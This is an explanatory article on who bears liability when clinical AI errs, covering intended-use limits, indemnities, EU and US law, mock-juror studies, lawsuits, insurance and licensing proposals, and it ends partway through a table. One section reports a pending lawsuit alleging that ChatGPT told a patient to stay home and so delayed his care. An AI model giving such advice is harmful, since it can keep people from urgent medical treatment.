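Developers have an incentive to define a tool's intended use as narrowly as they can without losing sales. A company might exclude treated eyes, cloudy lenses, poor lighting and patients over 70 while selling the tool to clinics where at least one exclusion applies to many patients. Almost any miss would then be off-label, and the clinic would be at fault. Such limits deserve less weight in court than limits that staff can follow while still using the tool for its marketed purpose. Rapid VO's limit on slice thickness is easy to follow because the scan data include the thickness.

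The problem is more extreme with general assistants. OpenAI states that clinicians remain responsible for all care decisions, which is an attempt to make them bear the consequences of every use without ruling any out. That is reasonable when the clinician can check the answer, but much less so when she asked because she didn't know the subject.

### When nobody checks the result

In the third version, the patient visits a primary care clinic, where an assistant photographs her eyes. The software reports that it detected no disease, and no specialist looks at the photographs. LumineticsCore is designed to be used this way.

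The family doctor can't reasonably be blamed for missing damage in an image she wasn't expected to read. To hold her liable, the patient would have to point to another mistake, such as using the tool on someone it isn't meant for or ignoring the patient's complaint of worsening sight. The clinic could be negligent if it let untrained staff take the photographs or never checked how often the software failed. Otherwise the developer is the natural defendant, because its product made the diagnosis and no clinician signed off on it.

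The patient still has to prove a defect or negligence. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients screened have serious damage and the software detects 90% of them. It will miss five of the 50 even if it works as designed. A court might find that none of the five has a claim, although each received a wrong diagnosis.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, wants developers to take on more of the liability. In a policy summary, the AMA (2019) states that developers of autonomous clinical AI are "in the best position to manage issues of liability" from system failure or misdiagnosis. It argues that liability should fall on whoever best knows the risks and can best reduce them. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use an AI system, and the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk, the AMA holds that the hospital or insurer should bear all the liability.

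The AMA has an interest in directing claims away from doctors. Its argument is still good for autonomous tools, because the developer chose the threshold at which the software reports disease and has the test results, while the family doctor sees only the software's answer. The argument is weaker where a doctor reviews each case. But the AMA's policy mainly concerns tools that diagnose alone, while the FSMB's mainly concerns doctors who use AI in their practice, so the two are easier to reconcile than they first appear.

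LumineticsCore's maker, then called IDx, accepted the AMA's position early. In the AMA's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*, the company's founder, Michael Abramoff, said "We see liability as essential" and compared its responsibility to a doctor's. The comparison doesn't settle which misdiagnoses the company would pay for, because doctors are liable only for negligent ones. If the company means to follow the same standard, the five patients above may get nothing. If it means to pay for any misdiagnosis within the tool's task, it is offering much more than US law normally requires. A patient who wanted to rely on the statement would probably also need the wording of the company's agreement with the clinic, since a public statement is not the same as a contract.

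A narrow task makes such a promise affordable. A company can estimate what the promise will cost and insure against it if it knows how many people its software will screen, how many of them have the disease and how often the software misses it. The maker of an assistant that answers any clinical question can't do either nearly as well.

State boards are also looking at autonomous tools. The FSMB (2026) set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards on the use of AI in medicine, especially tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. Boards usually have power over doctors' licences, so it isn't obvious what they could do when a program is the only decision-maker in a case.

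A 2025 California law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Neither the developer nor the clinic could use this defence in the third version of the case.

California's AB 316 doesn't automatically make the developer or the clinic liable. Defendants can still argue that the tool didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The developer could therefore blame the clinic's poor photographs, and the clinic could blame the developer's unclear instructions. California already held people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, so the law's main effect may be to spare courts disputes over whether software can take the blame. *AB 316 (Krell)*, an earlier analysis of the bill by the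 California Senate Judiciary Committee, lists labour unions among its supporters and the technology group TechNet and the state Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

### Contracts that move the cost

How much a hospital ultimately pays for a tool's error also depends on its contract with the developer. The main provision for this is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) recommends strong indemnities for healthcare AI because inaccurate or biased outputs can lead to missed diagnoses and other clinical errors.

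Vendors try to narrow the indemnities they offer. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, an indemnity may cover only "authorized" or "intended" uses, exclude outputs generated in response to a user's prompts, and cap the total payout. For an assistant that only responds to prompts, excluding those outputs would remove almost all of the protection.

Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay the eye patient $2 million, and the developer's indemnity is capped at $500,000 and limited to intended uses. In the first version of the case, the hospital recovers $500,000 from the developer and pays the other $1.5 million itself. In the second, where the patient had scars, the hospital pays the full $2 million. Excluding treated eyes would therefore save the developer $500,000, even if the scars had nothing to do with the miss.

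Hospitals can negotiate with developers over who is liable when a tool errs. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Stanford HAI that hospitals are in a good position to bargain because many vendors want to sell to them, often in exchange for patient data. She advises hospitals to use licensing contracts to make developers carry a fair share of the liability and to override disclaimers that shift it to users. She also recommends recording which version of the model was in use, because without that record a hospital may not be able to show that an update caused the error.

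The NSO slides add that hospitals should ask developers for adequate insurance. This matters a good deal with start-ups, because a $2 million indemnity is worth little from a company with $200,000 in the bank. An individual doctor who signs up for a chatbot usually has to accept the standard terms, so she is in a weaker position than a hospital in almost every respect.

The patient didn't sign the contract, so these terms don't change what she has to prove. But they can affect whether she gets paid if the losing defendant has no money and no right to recover any from the others.

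### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules with ones that expressly treat software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules, so two patients harmed by similar tools on the same day could have different rights.

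Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient doesn't have to show anyone was careless. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software counts as a product however a company supplies it, including as a cloud service.

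Narrow labelling still matters, because a court must consider the product's instructions and the needs of its intended users. But the court must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. In the second version of the case, a developer that knew clinics often photographed treated eyes couldn't rely on the exclusion alone. A court must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. A patient could argue that this describes a tool for finding eye disease before it causes blindness, although the developer might reply that the tool only provides information and that treatment prevents the damage.

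Under the directive, a developer's liability to the patient isn't reduced when a third party's mistake contributed to the injury along with a defect. In the first version of the case, if the product was defective, the developer would owe the patient full compensation even though the ophthalmologist had signed the report. It could then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The developer also can't use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone she is responsible for, can reduce that liability.

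A patient would still struggle to prove her claim without evidence held by the developer. Once she has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the directive allows a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. In the eye case, that evidence might include test results for treated eyes, the log of her examination and complaints from other clinics.

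Courts must also presume certain facts unless the developer disproves them. They presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use. If there is a defect and the injury is of a kind that typically follows from it, they presume that the defect caused the injury. When technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, courts presume it if the patient shows that it is likely.

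That last rule could reduce the advantage a maker gets from an opaque system. A patient suing over a stroke alarm may be able to prove the defect from test data. One suing over an LLM might have no realistic way to show why it gave a particular answer, so she has a better argument for the presumption. She still needs some evidence that the answer came from a defect and wasn't just one of the errors expected of a reasonably safe product, and it isn't clear how courts will separate the two.

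A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, unless the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a manufacturer should be considered to keep control of a product as long as it can supply updates, which for most clinical AI means as long as the tool is in use.

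The directive has to become national law before a patient can normally use it against a company, and many countries were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished this process by late summer and twelve had draft laws. Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland hadn't published a draft, though the government still expected to meet the deadline. The national laws will also differ. A manufacturer may normally escape liability if science at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but Finland doesn't allow this defence. Finland and Sweden also propose an easier test for the presumption about difficult cases, and that test may conflict with the directive.

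National law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left, including how to assign responsibility among the companies involved in one system. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that by late October, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring such rules back.

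Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes an Italian decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives people harmed by AI access to evidence, a presumption of causation that defendants can rebut, and the right to claim directly from the defendant's insurer. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to bring software and AI under strict product liability, but its final report is not expected until late 2027, according to the Legal 500 article.

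### When a hospital repurposes a general system

Suppose a European hospital takes a general LLM that can read images, instructs it to look for eye disease, and starts using it on patients. The LLM's developer never offered it for that purpose. Article 25 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers such cases.

The AI Act imposes its strictest ordinary duties on the provider of a "high-risk" system, normally the organisation that developed it. A medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Under *Article 25* of the Act (European Commission), anyone else becomes the provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that a system may need to meet new requirements when someone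 uses it in a new context.

The hospital in the example would probably fall into the last group, assuming its eye tool needs an outside assessment. It would then have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, arrange human oversight and get the system assessed. Few hospitals are equipped to do this. Responsibility is less clear if one doctor uploads a retinal photograph to a chatbot. She has used the system for another purpose, but it would be hard to argue that she has changed its intended purpose for everyone.

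The original developer stops being the provider of the repurposed system. Since a July 2026 amendment, Article 25 has specified the help that the developer owes the new provider, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A hospital would need these to judge whether a general model can do one job safely.

But the developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The maker of a general model could therefore add one sentence to its terms and leave the hospital with the provider's duties but without the information needed to carry them out. The exception can be defended on the grounds that a company that forbids a use shouldn't have to support it, but that would be harder to argue if the company advertised the model to hospitals.

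Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company whose model the system uses, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. A hospital is unlikely to get one from a developer that has ruled out high-risk uses, so it makes sense to ask before building anything.

Article 25 allocates regulatory duties and doesn't determine who compensates a patient, but the two can be connected. Under the product liability directive, an organisation counts as a product's manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service commercially. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can also lead a court to presume a defect. A private hospital that repurposed an LLM could therefore owe compensation as a device company would, even without proof that it was careless. This is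 less certain for a public hospital, which may not be acting commercially.

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, these duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, a year later than originally planned. They start on 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses, which the AI Act lists separately. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including those in Article 25.

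High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A stroke alarm with fixed software might stay exempt for years, while a tool built on someone else's LLM could lose its exemption at the next model update if that update counts as a significant design change.

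## How blame and cost fall in practice

Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so much of the evidence on whom they would blame comes from experiments with mock jurors, who read an invented malpractice case and decide whether the doctor is at fault. Other evidence comes from older rulings on medical software, unresolved lawsuits, and more than a thousand incident reports, which seldom show what went wrong.

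### When a radiologist overrules the software

In a 2025 experiment, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues recruited 1,334 adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Some read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Others read about a missed lung cancer that killed the patient. The researchers varied whether an AI had also missed the problem or had correctly flagged it.

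In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), Bettelheim reports that jurors were harder on the radiologist when the AI had been right: 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it when no AI was used.

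There is some reason to judge the radiologist more harshly, because she dismissed a correct warning, much as if she had ignored a colleague. But jurors at a trial see only the alert that turned out to be right, not the false ones she correctly dismissed the same week.

Jurors who learned the AI's error rates were less likely to side with the patient. The researchers used the false discovery rate, which is the share of alerts that are wrong, and the false omission rate, which is the share of all-clears that are wrong. In the earlier example of Viz.AI's stroke alarm, 100 of 1,000 patients had a blockage, and the software gave about 88 correct alerts and 94 false ones. The two rates would be:

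- false discovery rate = 94 ÷ (88 + 94) ≈ 52%
- false omission rate = 12 ÷ (12 + 806) ≈ 1.5%

A radiologist who dismissed a correct alert could therefore tell the jury that about half of all alerts are false. She would need her own hospital's figure, though, because the rate depends on how many patients have a blockage. If half of them did, as in many companies' test sets, the false discovery rate would be only about 11%, and dismissing an alert would look much more careless. A doctor who overruled a general assistant would rarely have either rate to cite.

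### A second look at the scan

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in 2026, reports a follow-up experiment with 282 participants. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers reused the hypothetical case but varied how the radiologist worked. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when she reviewed it twice.

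She reached the same wrong conclusion both times, so the second look helped her defence but not the patient. Jurors may have been more lenient because they saw the extra review as a sign of care, but the researchers didn't test this. A hospital could adopt double review for legal reasons and find it catches few additional errors. In dermatology, for example, physicians who answered before seeing an LLM's advice still missed most of its errors.

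Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. If a radiologist ordered another scan whenever she disagreed with a stroke alarm alert, she could rescan up to 94 patients without a blockage for every 1,000 she saw.

### Following or rejecting a treatment recommendation

In an earlier experiment on treatment advice, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. According to HealthExec, each participant read one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care and a physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

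Doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting AI advice to provide standard care, but rejecting nonstandard advice gave them no similar protection. Some legal scholars had expected doctors to face more liability for following nonstandard advice, which would have discouraged them from using the software. Stremitzer told Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, that the results don't support this fear. He still advises doctors to reject a recommendation they strongly believe is wrong, because doing so could prevent harm.

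Both sets of experiments suggest that agreeing with the software is often legally safer. This is a problem for supervision because automation bias already pushes doctors to agree. A doctor who is fairly sure that an AI recommendation is wrong also has to consider how her disagreement would look in court.

Verdicts in these experiments may differ from real ones because real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. But *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is likely to influence whether physicians follow AI advice and whether hospitals adopt the tools. So the experiments can matter even if few cases go to trial. They don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who used a narrow tool outside its task, or who relied on a general assistant for a question she couldn't answer herself.

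### What courts decided about earlier software

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside healthcare. The medical cases fell into three groups.

Some patients sued over software that managed care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court let stand a claim that a confusing screen led physicians to believe they had scheduled a medication when they hadn't. Other cases involved software inside devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, an infusion pump's very narrow task didn't prevent someone from making an error while reprogramming it, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine.

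The remaining cases are the closest to clinical AI because the doctors had consulted software about a patient. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as "normal", and he died weeks later. The claim against the physicians alleged that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves, and the court let it go to trial. The court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave physicians the final decision.

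This precedent is attractive to developers. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites *Sampson* to suggest that contracts may be a useful defence. HLC adds that developers could reduce the risk of litigation by stating in marketing and training materials that a tool is only an adjunct to a doctor's judgement. Such a statement costs a developer little, and the supervising doctor may never see the licence that makes her responsible.

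Patients in the cases that Mello and Guha studied also struggled when they could show that software had failed but not how or why. Failures are easier to explain in a narrow tool with fixed rules. But the courts drew little distinction between AI and ordinary software, so a ruling about an old scheduling program could affect a later case about an LLM.

### The sinus-surgery lawsuits

The best-known current lawsuits concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to it in 2021. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, describes two patients who had strokes after the same surgeon performed their sinus operations in Texas in 2022 and 2023. Both sued, alleging that the AI contributed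 to injuries to an artery supplying the brain.

One patient, Erin Ralph, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. The other, Donna Fernihough, alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market with a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the technology. Her suit also claims that the surgeon had warned the company about unresolved problems. The reporters couldn't establish whether he gave that warning or verify the suits' other allegations. They found a federal record showing that Acclarent paid the surgeon more than $550,000 in consulting fees, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. The payments are relevant to his independence, but they don't show what caused the strokes.

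Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI. Both suits were still under way in February 2026. In the Ralph case, the Texas Court of Appeals directed the trial court to vacate an order in her favour (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the software was at fault.

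The two patients may also have to prove which part of the product failed. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of a patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points. But most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were, which the system already tracked before it had AI. A fault in the older tracking function could still make the product defective, but it wouldn't show that the AI was to blame.

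### A claim against a general chatbot

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI over medical advice from GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model the company has since retired. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026), he claims the chatbot told him to stay home and limit his movement when he had dizzy spells, and said that tenderness in his groin was probably not dangerous. He went to hospital the next day with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. His doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused it.

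Entrepreneur's *A Florida Pastor Is Suing OpenAI* reports that the pastor accuses the company of negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine, and that OpenAI repeated its disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI also replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. No court has ruled on his allegations. The case might test how much protection the disclaimer gives.

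ChatGPT was a consumer product in this case, so no clinician had signed off on its advice. That makes OpenAI a more obvious defendant than the developer in *Sampson*, but Winters would still have to show that better answers would have led him to seek care in time. He wants the court to make ChatGPT end conversations when someone needs immediate medical help. This form of escalation would depend on the chatbot detecting the emergency, which he says it failed to do in his case.

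### Incident reports and recalls

Over about three years before TruDi had AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Over roughly the next four years, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. That is about nine times as many per year, but the rate per operation would be unchanged if surgeons also used the system nine times as often. Publicity may also have prompted more people to file reports.

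The wider data have the same weakness. The Tuoi Tre News article found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Many of the others may have been unrelated to AI, although a nurse who notices a wrong reading may not know that an algorithm produced it. The FDA warns that reports often lack detail, that several can describe one incident, and that it can't assign blame from reports alone.

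Medtronic's heart monitors show how hard it can be to assign blame. According to at least 16 reports, the AI-assisted monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that a monitor had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the other reports to user confusion and to problems displaying the data. The company may be right, but it was judging its own product and declined to explain each incident fully. A confusing display can also be a design fault, so the manufacturer may still be responsible when a user makes a mistake.

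An investigator trying to tell a product fault from misuse would need the software version, the input, the output and a record of what the user did next. The investigator would also need to know whether the patient was within the tool's intended use, which is much easier to establish for a stroke alarm than for a chatbot. A report that the software missed a bleed isn't enough to tell whether the cause was an expected error, a faulty update or a scan from a patient the tool was never meant for.

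Recalls are better evidence of a problem with the product itself. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls in a 2025 research letter cited by Tuoi Tre News. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed some faults. But a recall can concern a part other than the AI, and it doesn't show whether anyone used the device outside its task.

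### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

When a partly automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up with most of the blame. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* that clinicians could likewise bear legal liability for errors over which they have limited control.

The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* says that clinicians may face an allegation of negligence if they reject good AI advice, but become the obvious target for a claim if they follow bad advice. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) adds that the standard of care may come to include AI, which would make it harder for doctors to avoid the problem by refusing to use the software.

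The usual reply is that clinicians are responsible for what they sign. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* argues that a doctor who signs off on an AI's misdiagnosis is liable for it. The doctor can examine the patient and reject the AI's advice, and personal responsibility gives her a reason to check it. The article also points out that a patient can't sue a software program, but the patient may be able to sue its developer.

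*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that liability sinks remain a concern even if employers usually pay the damages, because a lawsuit can still harm a clinician personally and professionally. It also argues that developers have too little incentive to improve their systems if they don't bear the cost of errors, and that they face nothing comparable to the professional regulation that removes poor clinicians. The last point is overstated for medical devices, since regulators can act against manufacturers and recalls happen, but it is stronger for general assistants that avoid device regulation.

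The evidence supports part of the liability-sink argument. In *Sampson*, the claim against the physicians went ahead, while the developer used its licence to escape an ordinary negligence claim. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The studies of human review also suggest that clinicians often miss AI errors even when checking is their job.

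But the harshest verdicts in Bernstein's experiments don't fit the argument well. The radiologist had overruled software that was right, so jurors blamed her for her own mistake. They were more lenient when the software had made the same mistake. Jurors judged only the radiologist's duty of care, so the experiments can't show how a jury would divide blame between her and the developer.

A clinician may escape liability without the developer becoming liable. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) considers a clinician who reasonably relied on an AI output that turned out to be wrong. She could argue that she wasn't negligent, and the patient might then have to claim against the developer or supplier. British product liability law dates from 1987, and the Medical Protection Society thinks most AI systems fall outside it. If so, the patient could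 bear the loss.

The argument for holding the signing clinician responsible is strongest when she has the skill, information and time to check the tool's output. Without them, her signature gives the patient little protection.

Doctors' organisations want the law to reflect this. In a Medical Protection Society example reproduced in Pulse, a GP raises a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin on an AI's recommendation, and the patient has a haemorrhage. The society argues that the GP remains responsible for the prescription but that the developer should share the liability. Sharing liability seems fair here, since a GP can check a warfarin dose.

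In October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. The AMA argues that many aspects of developing and deploying AI are outside physicians' control (Vaidya, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, 2026).

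The AMA adopted a policy on 9 November calling for laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The policy also calls for the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient. Protecting doctors who reject AI advice would address the bias shown in Bernstein's results, but broad protection could also cover a radiologist who dismissed a correct alert without looking at the scan. A law that protected only doctors who recorded a reason for disagreeing would be easier to defend.

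### How insurers treat AI

Malpractice insurance has traditionally covered the clinician, not the software. Bizcommunity, writing from a malpractice-insurance perspective, says insurers view AI as a tool and require clear records made at the time. A doctor who disagrees with the software should record why and what she did next. This is sensible for an occasional difficult case, but a radiologist who dismissed dozens of false alerts a week would have to explain each one in writing.

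If an autonomous tool makes an error in a case no clinician reviewed, and no clinician was negligent, a policy that covers clinicians' negligence may not pay. The hospital might claim on its general liability policy instead, but in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in such policies. General liability policies often exclude professional services as well, so a hospital can tell whether any of its policies covers the tool only by reading them all together.

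Other insurance covers the performance of a particular AI system. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold policies that back an AI developer's promise to meet an agreed standard with its product. The premium is fairly easy to estimate for a narrow tool.

Suppose a company wants insurance for a tool that screens 10,000 people a year for eye disease. If 5% have serious disease and the tool misses 10% of them, it will miss 50 cases. If one miss in 50 leads to a successful claim, and the average payment is $500,000, the expected cost is:

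10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × (1/50) × $500,000 = $500,000 a year, or $50 per person screened.

The insurer would add its own costs and a margin for uncertainty. If an update doubled the miss rate, the expected cost would rise to $100 per person, so the insurer would have good reason to require notice of updates and regular monitoring. It could also refuse to cover patients outside the named task. A clinic that used the tool on eyes with laser scars could then lose both its insurance and the developer's indemnity.

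An insurer could cap payments or charge a high premium for a general assistant, whose error rates are mostly unknown. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Insurers would need the same data to set a sensible premium.

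## Proposals for supervising systems that do many tasks

Narrow tools are generally easier to test and insure, but many doctors already use general assistants. Researchers and a US government agency have therefore proposed ways to supervise systems that do many tasks.

In *Guardrails for the use of generalist AI in cancer care* (2024), Stephen Gilbert and Jakob Kather of TU Dresden gave policymakers three options for general medical models: radically change the rules, block the models or limit them to narrower uses. Bosak (2024), in *Experts propose specific guidelines for the use and regulation of AI*, quotes Gilbert as saying that under existing rules, a regulator could approve a general model as a medical device and then restrict the clinical prompts it accepts. Gilbert dislikes this option because these models can answer new questions, and the rules that would confine them were written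 before anyone expected such models. He and Kather also think that nobody can stop patients and doctors from using unapproved systems, which is a good argument against blocking.

Regulators have mostly chosen to supervise products that count as devices according to narrow uses. The FDA and EU law both still tie a product to its intended use, and the FDA has proposed testing whether general models stay within their intended use. Outright bans are rare, though Illinois has banned AI therapy. Changes to the rules are mostly still being trialled, as in the UK's AI Airlock, where developers and the device regulator test new products under controlled conditions.

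US policy allows a fourth option, which is to exempt assistants for professionals from device regulation as decision support. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) also raises the concern that clinician review may not be a reliable safeguard.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing generative AI much as US authorities license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health policy institute where Eric Bressman is a fellow, a new federal board would ideally run the scheme and the FDA would still assess products before sale, so that developers wouldn't need approval from 50 states.

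A system would first take an AI version of the national medical board examinations. It would then practise under supervision at an accredited health system, as a newly qualified doctor does in a residency. Its licence would specify which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital could permit some or all of those functions and withdraw permission if local results were poor. The system would be tested on updated benchmarks every year, and the board could put it on probation, require extra guardrails or revoke its licence.

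Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in April 2026, which would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the federal health department. Alon Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI system would have to match or beat the median score of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. After supervised practice in that clinic, it might be licensed to take histories and recommend next steps there, but not to prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over serious cases and anything outside its scope, and its licence would need renewal every year or two.

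A licensing examination would probably exclude very few systems, since models already answer almost all licensing questions correctly. A high score is also weaker evidence of a model's overall ability than of a person's. A doctor who can answer hard questions about kidney disease can almost certainly copy a potassium result correctly, but a model's performance can vary much more from task to task.

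Supervised practice would therefore have to provide most of the evidence. By the rule of three, a licence covering ten functions would need 300 error-free cases for each function, or 3,000 in total, to put every error rate below about 1%. A large accredited hospital could collect these cases faster than a rural clinic, but its patients might be quite different from the clinic's.

Renewing a licence at fixed intervals, as doctors do, is also riskier for a model because its developer can replace it overnight. With an annual benchmark, a bad update could stay in use for months, so it would be safer to license a particular version and retest when it changes.

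In an editorial published with Bressman's article, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call Bressman's licensing proposal a "clever thought experiment". They argue that a central regulator would probably still have to assess each model's potential for harm before use, and they aren't sure that anyone could build licensing boards with enough expertise in medical AI. Bressman's plan partly answers the first objection by keeping the FDA involved.

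Under Bressman's scheme, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable for errors when the AI has a restricted licence or performs a higher-risk function, and developers become liable as the AI gains autonomy. This makes sense if supervising clinicians catch the AI's errors. If they miss most of them, a developer could apply for a restricted licence and leave the clinicians with the liability.

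### Bills that would let AI prescribe

U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if state law authorises it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it (PolicySoup, 2025). The bill tracker lists it as still in a House committee. Neither condition requires an examination or a period of supervised practice, so states that wanted these would have to add them. In *This Bill Could Make It Legal for AI to Prescribe Medicine* (Stewart, 2025), physicians who study AI say that an AI tool would need more research before it could write prescriptions, if it ever should.

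Advocacy groups have also written model bills for states to copy. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) separates informational from autonomous licences and sorts conditions by risk. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act* would recognise autonomous clinical AI as a type of healthcare provider, with state-funded payment for its services.

The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* proposes limiting the non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, that companies would owe if they followed the rules of a state trial programme. It also proposes that states automatically recognise software that the FDA has cleared. The damages limit would leave some patients without full compensation for errors. Automatic recognition would be reasonable if it covered only the use the FDA had reviewed, but risky if clearance for one task helped a company obtain a licence for others.

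Utah's prescription-renewal pilot already works somewhat like a limited licence. Bergman would prefer states to regulate scope of practice and supervision, and a federal office to certify competence. Bressman accepts that states will experiment but wants them to set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms."

### Five kinds of system in intensive care

*The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, by Freyer and colleagues, proposes sorting systems by how many tasks they do and how many patients and devices they manage. A system's type would determine how it is supervised and approved. In the table, a clinician who "decides" acts on each output, and one who "watches" can step in while the system works.

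| Type of system | Example | Clinician's role | Likely EU risk class (III is highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, one patient | Predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure | Decides | IIa–IIb |
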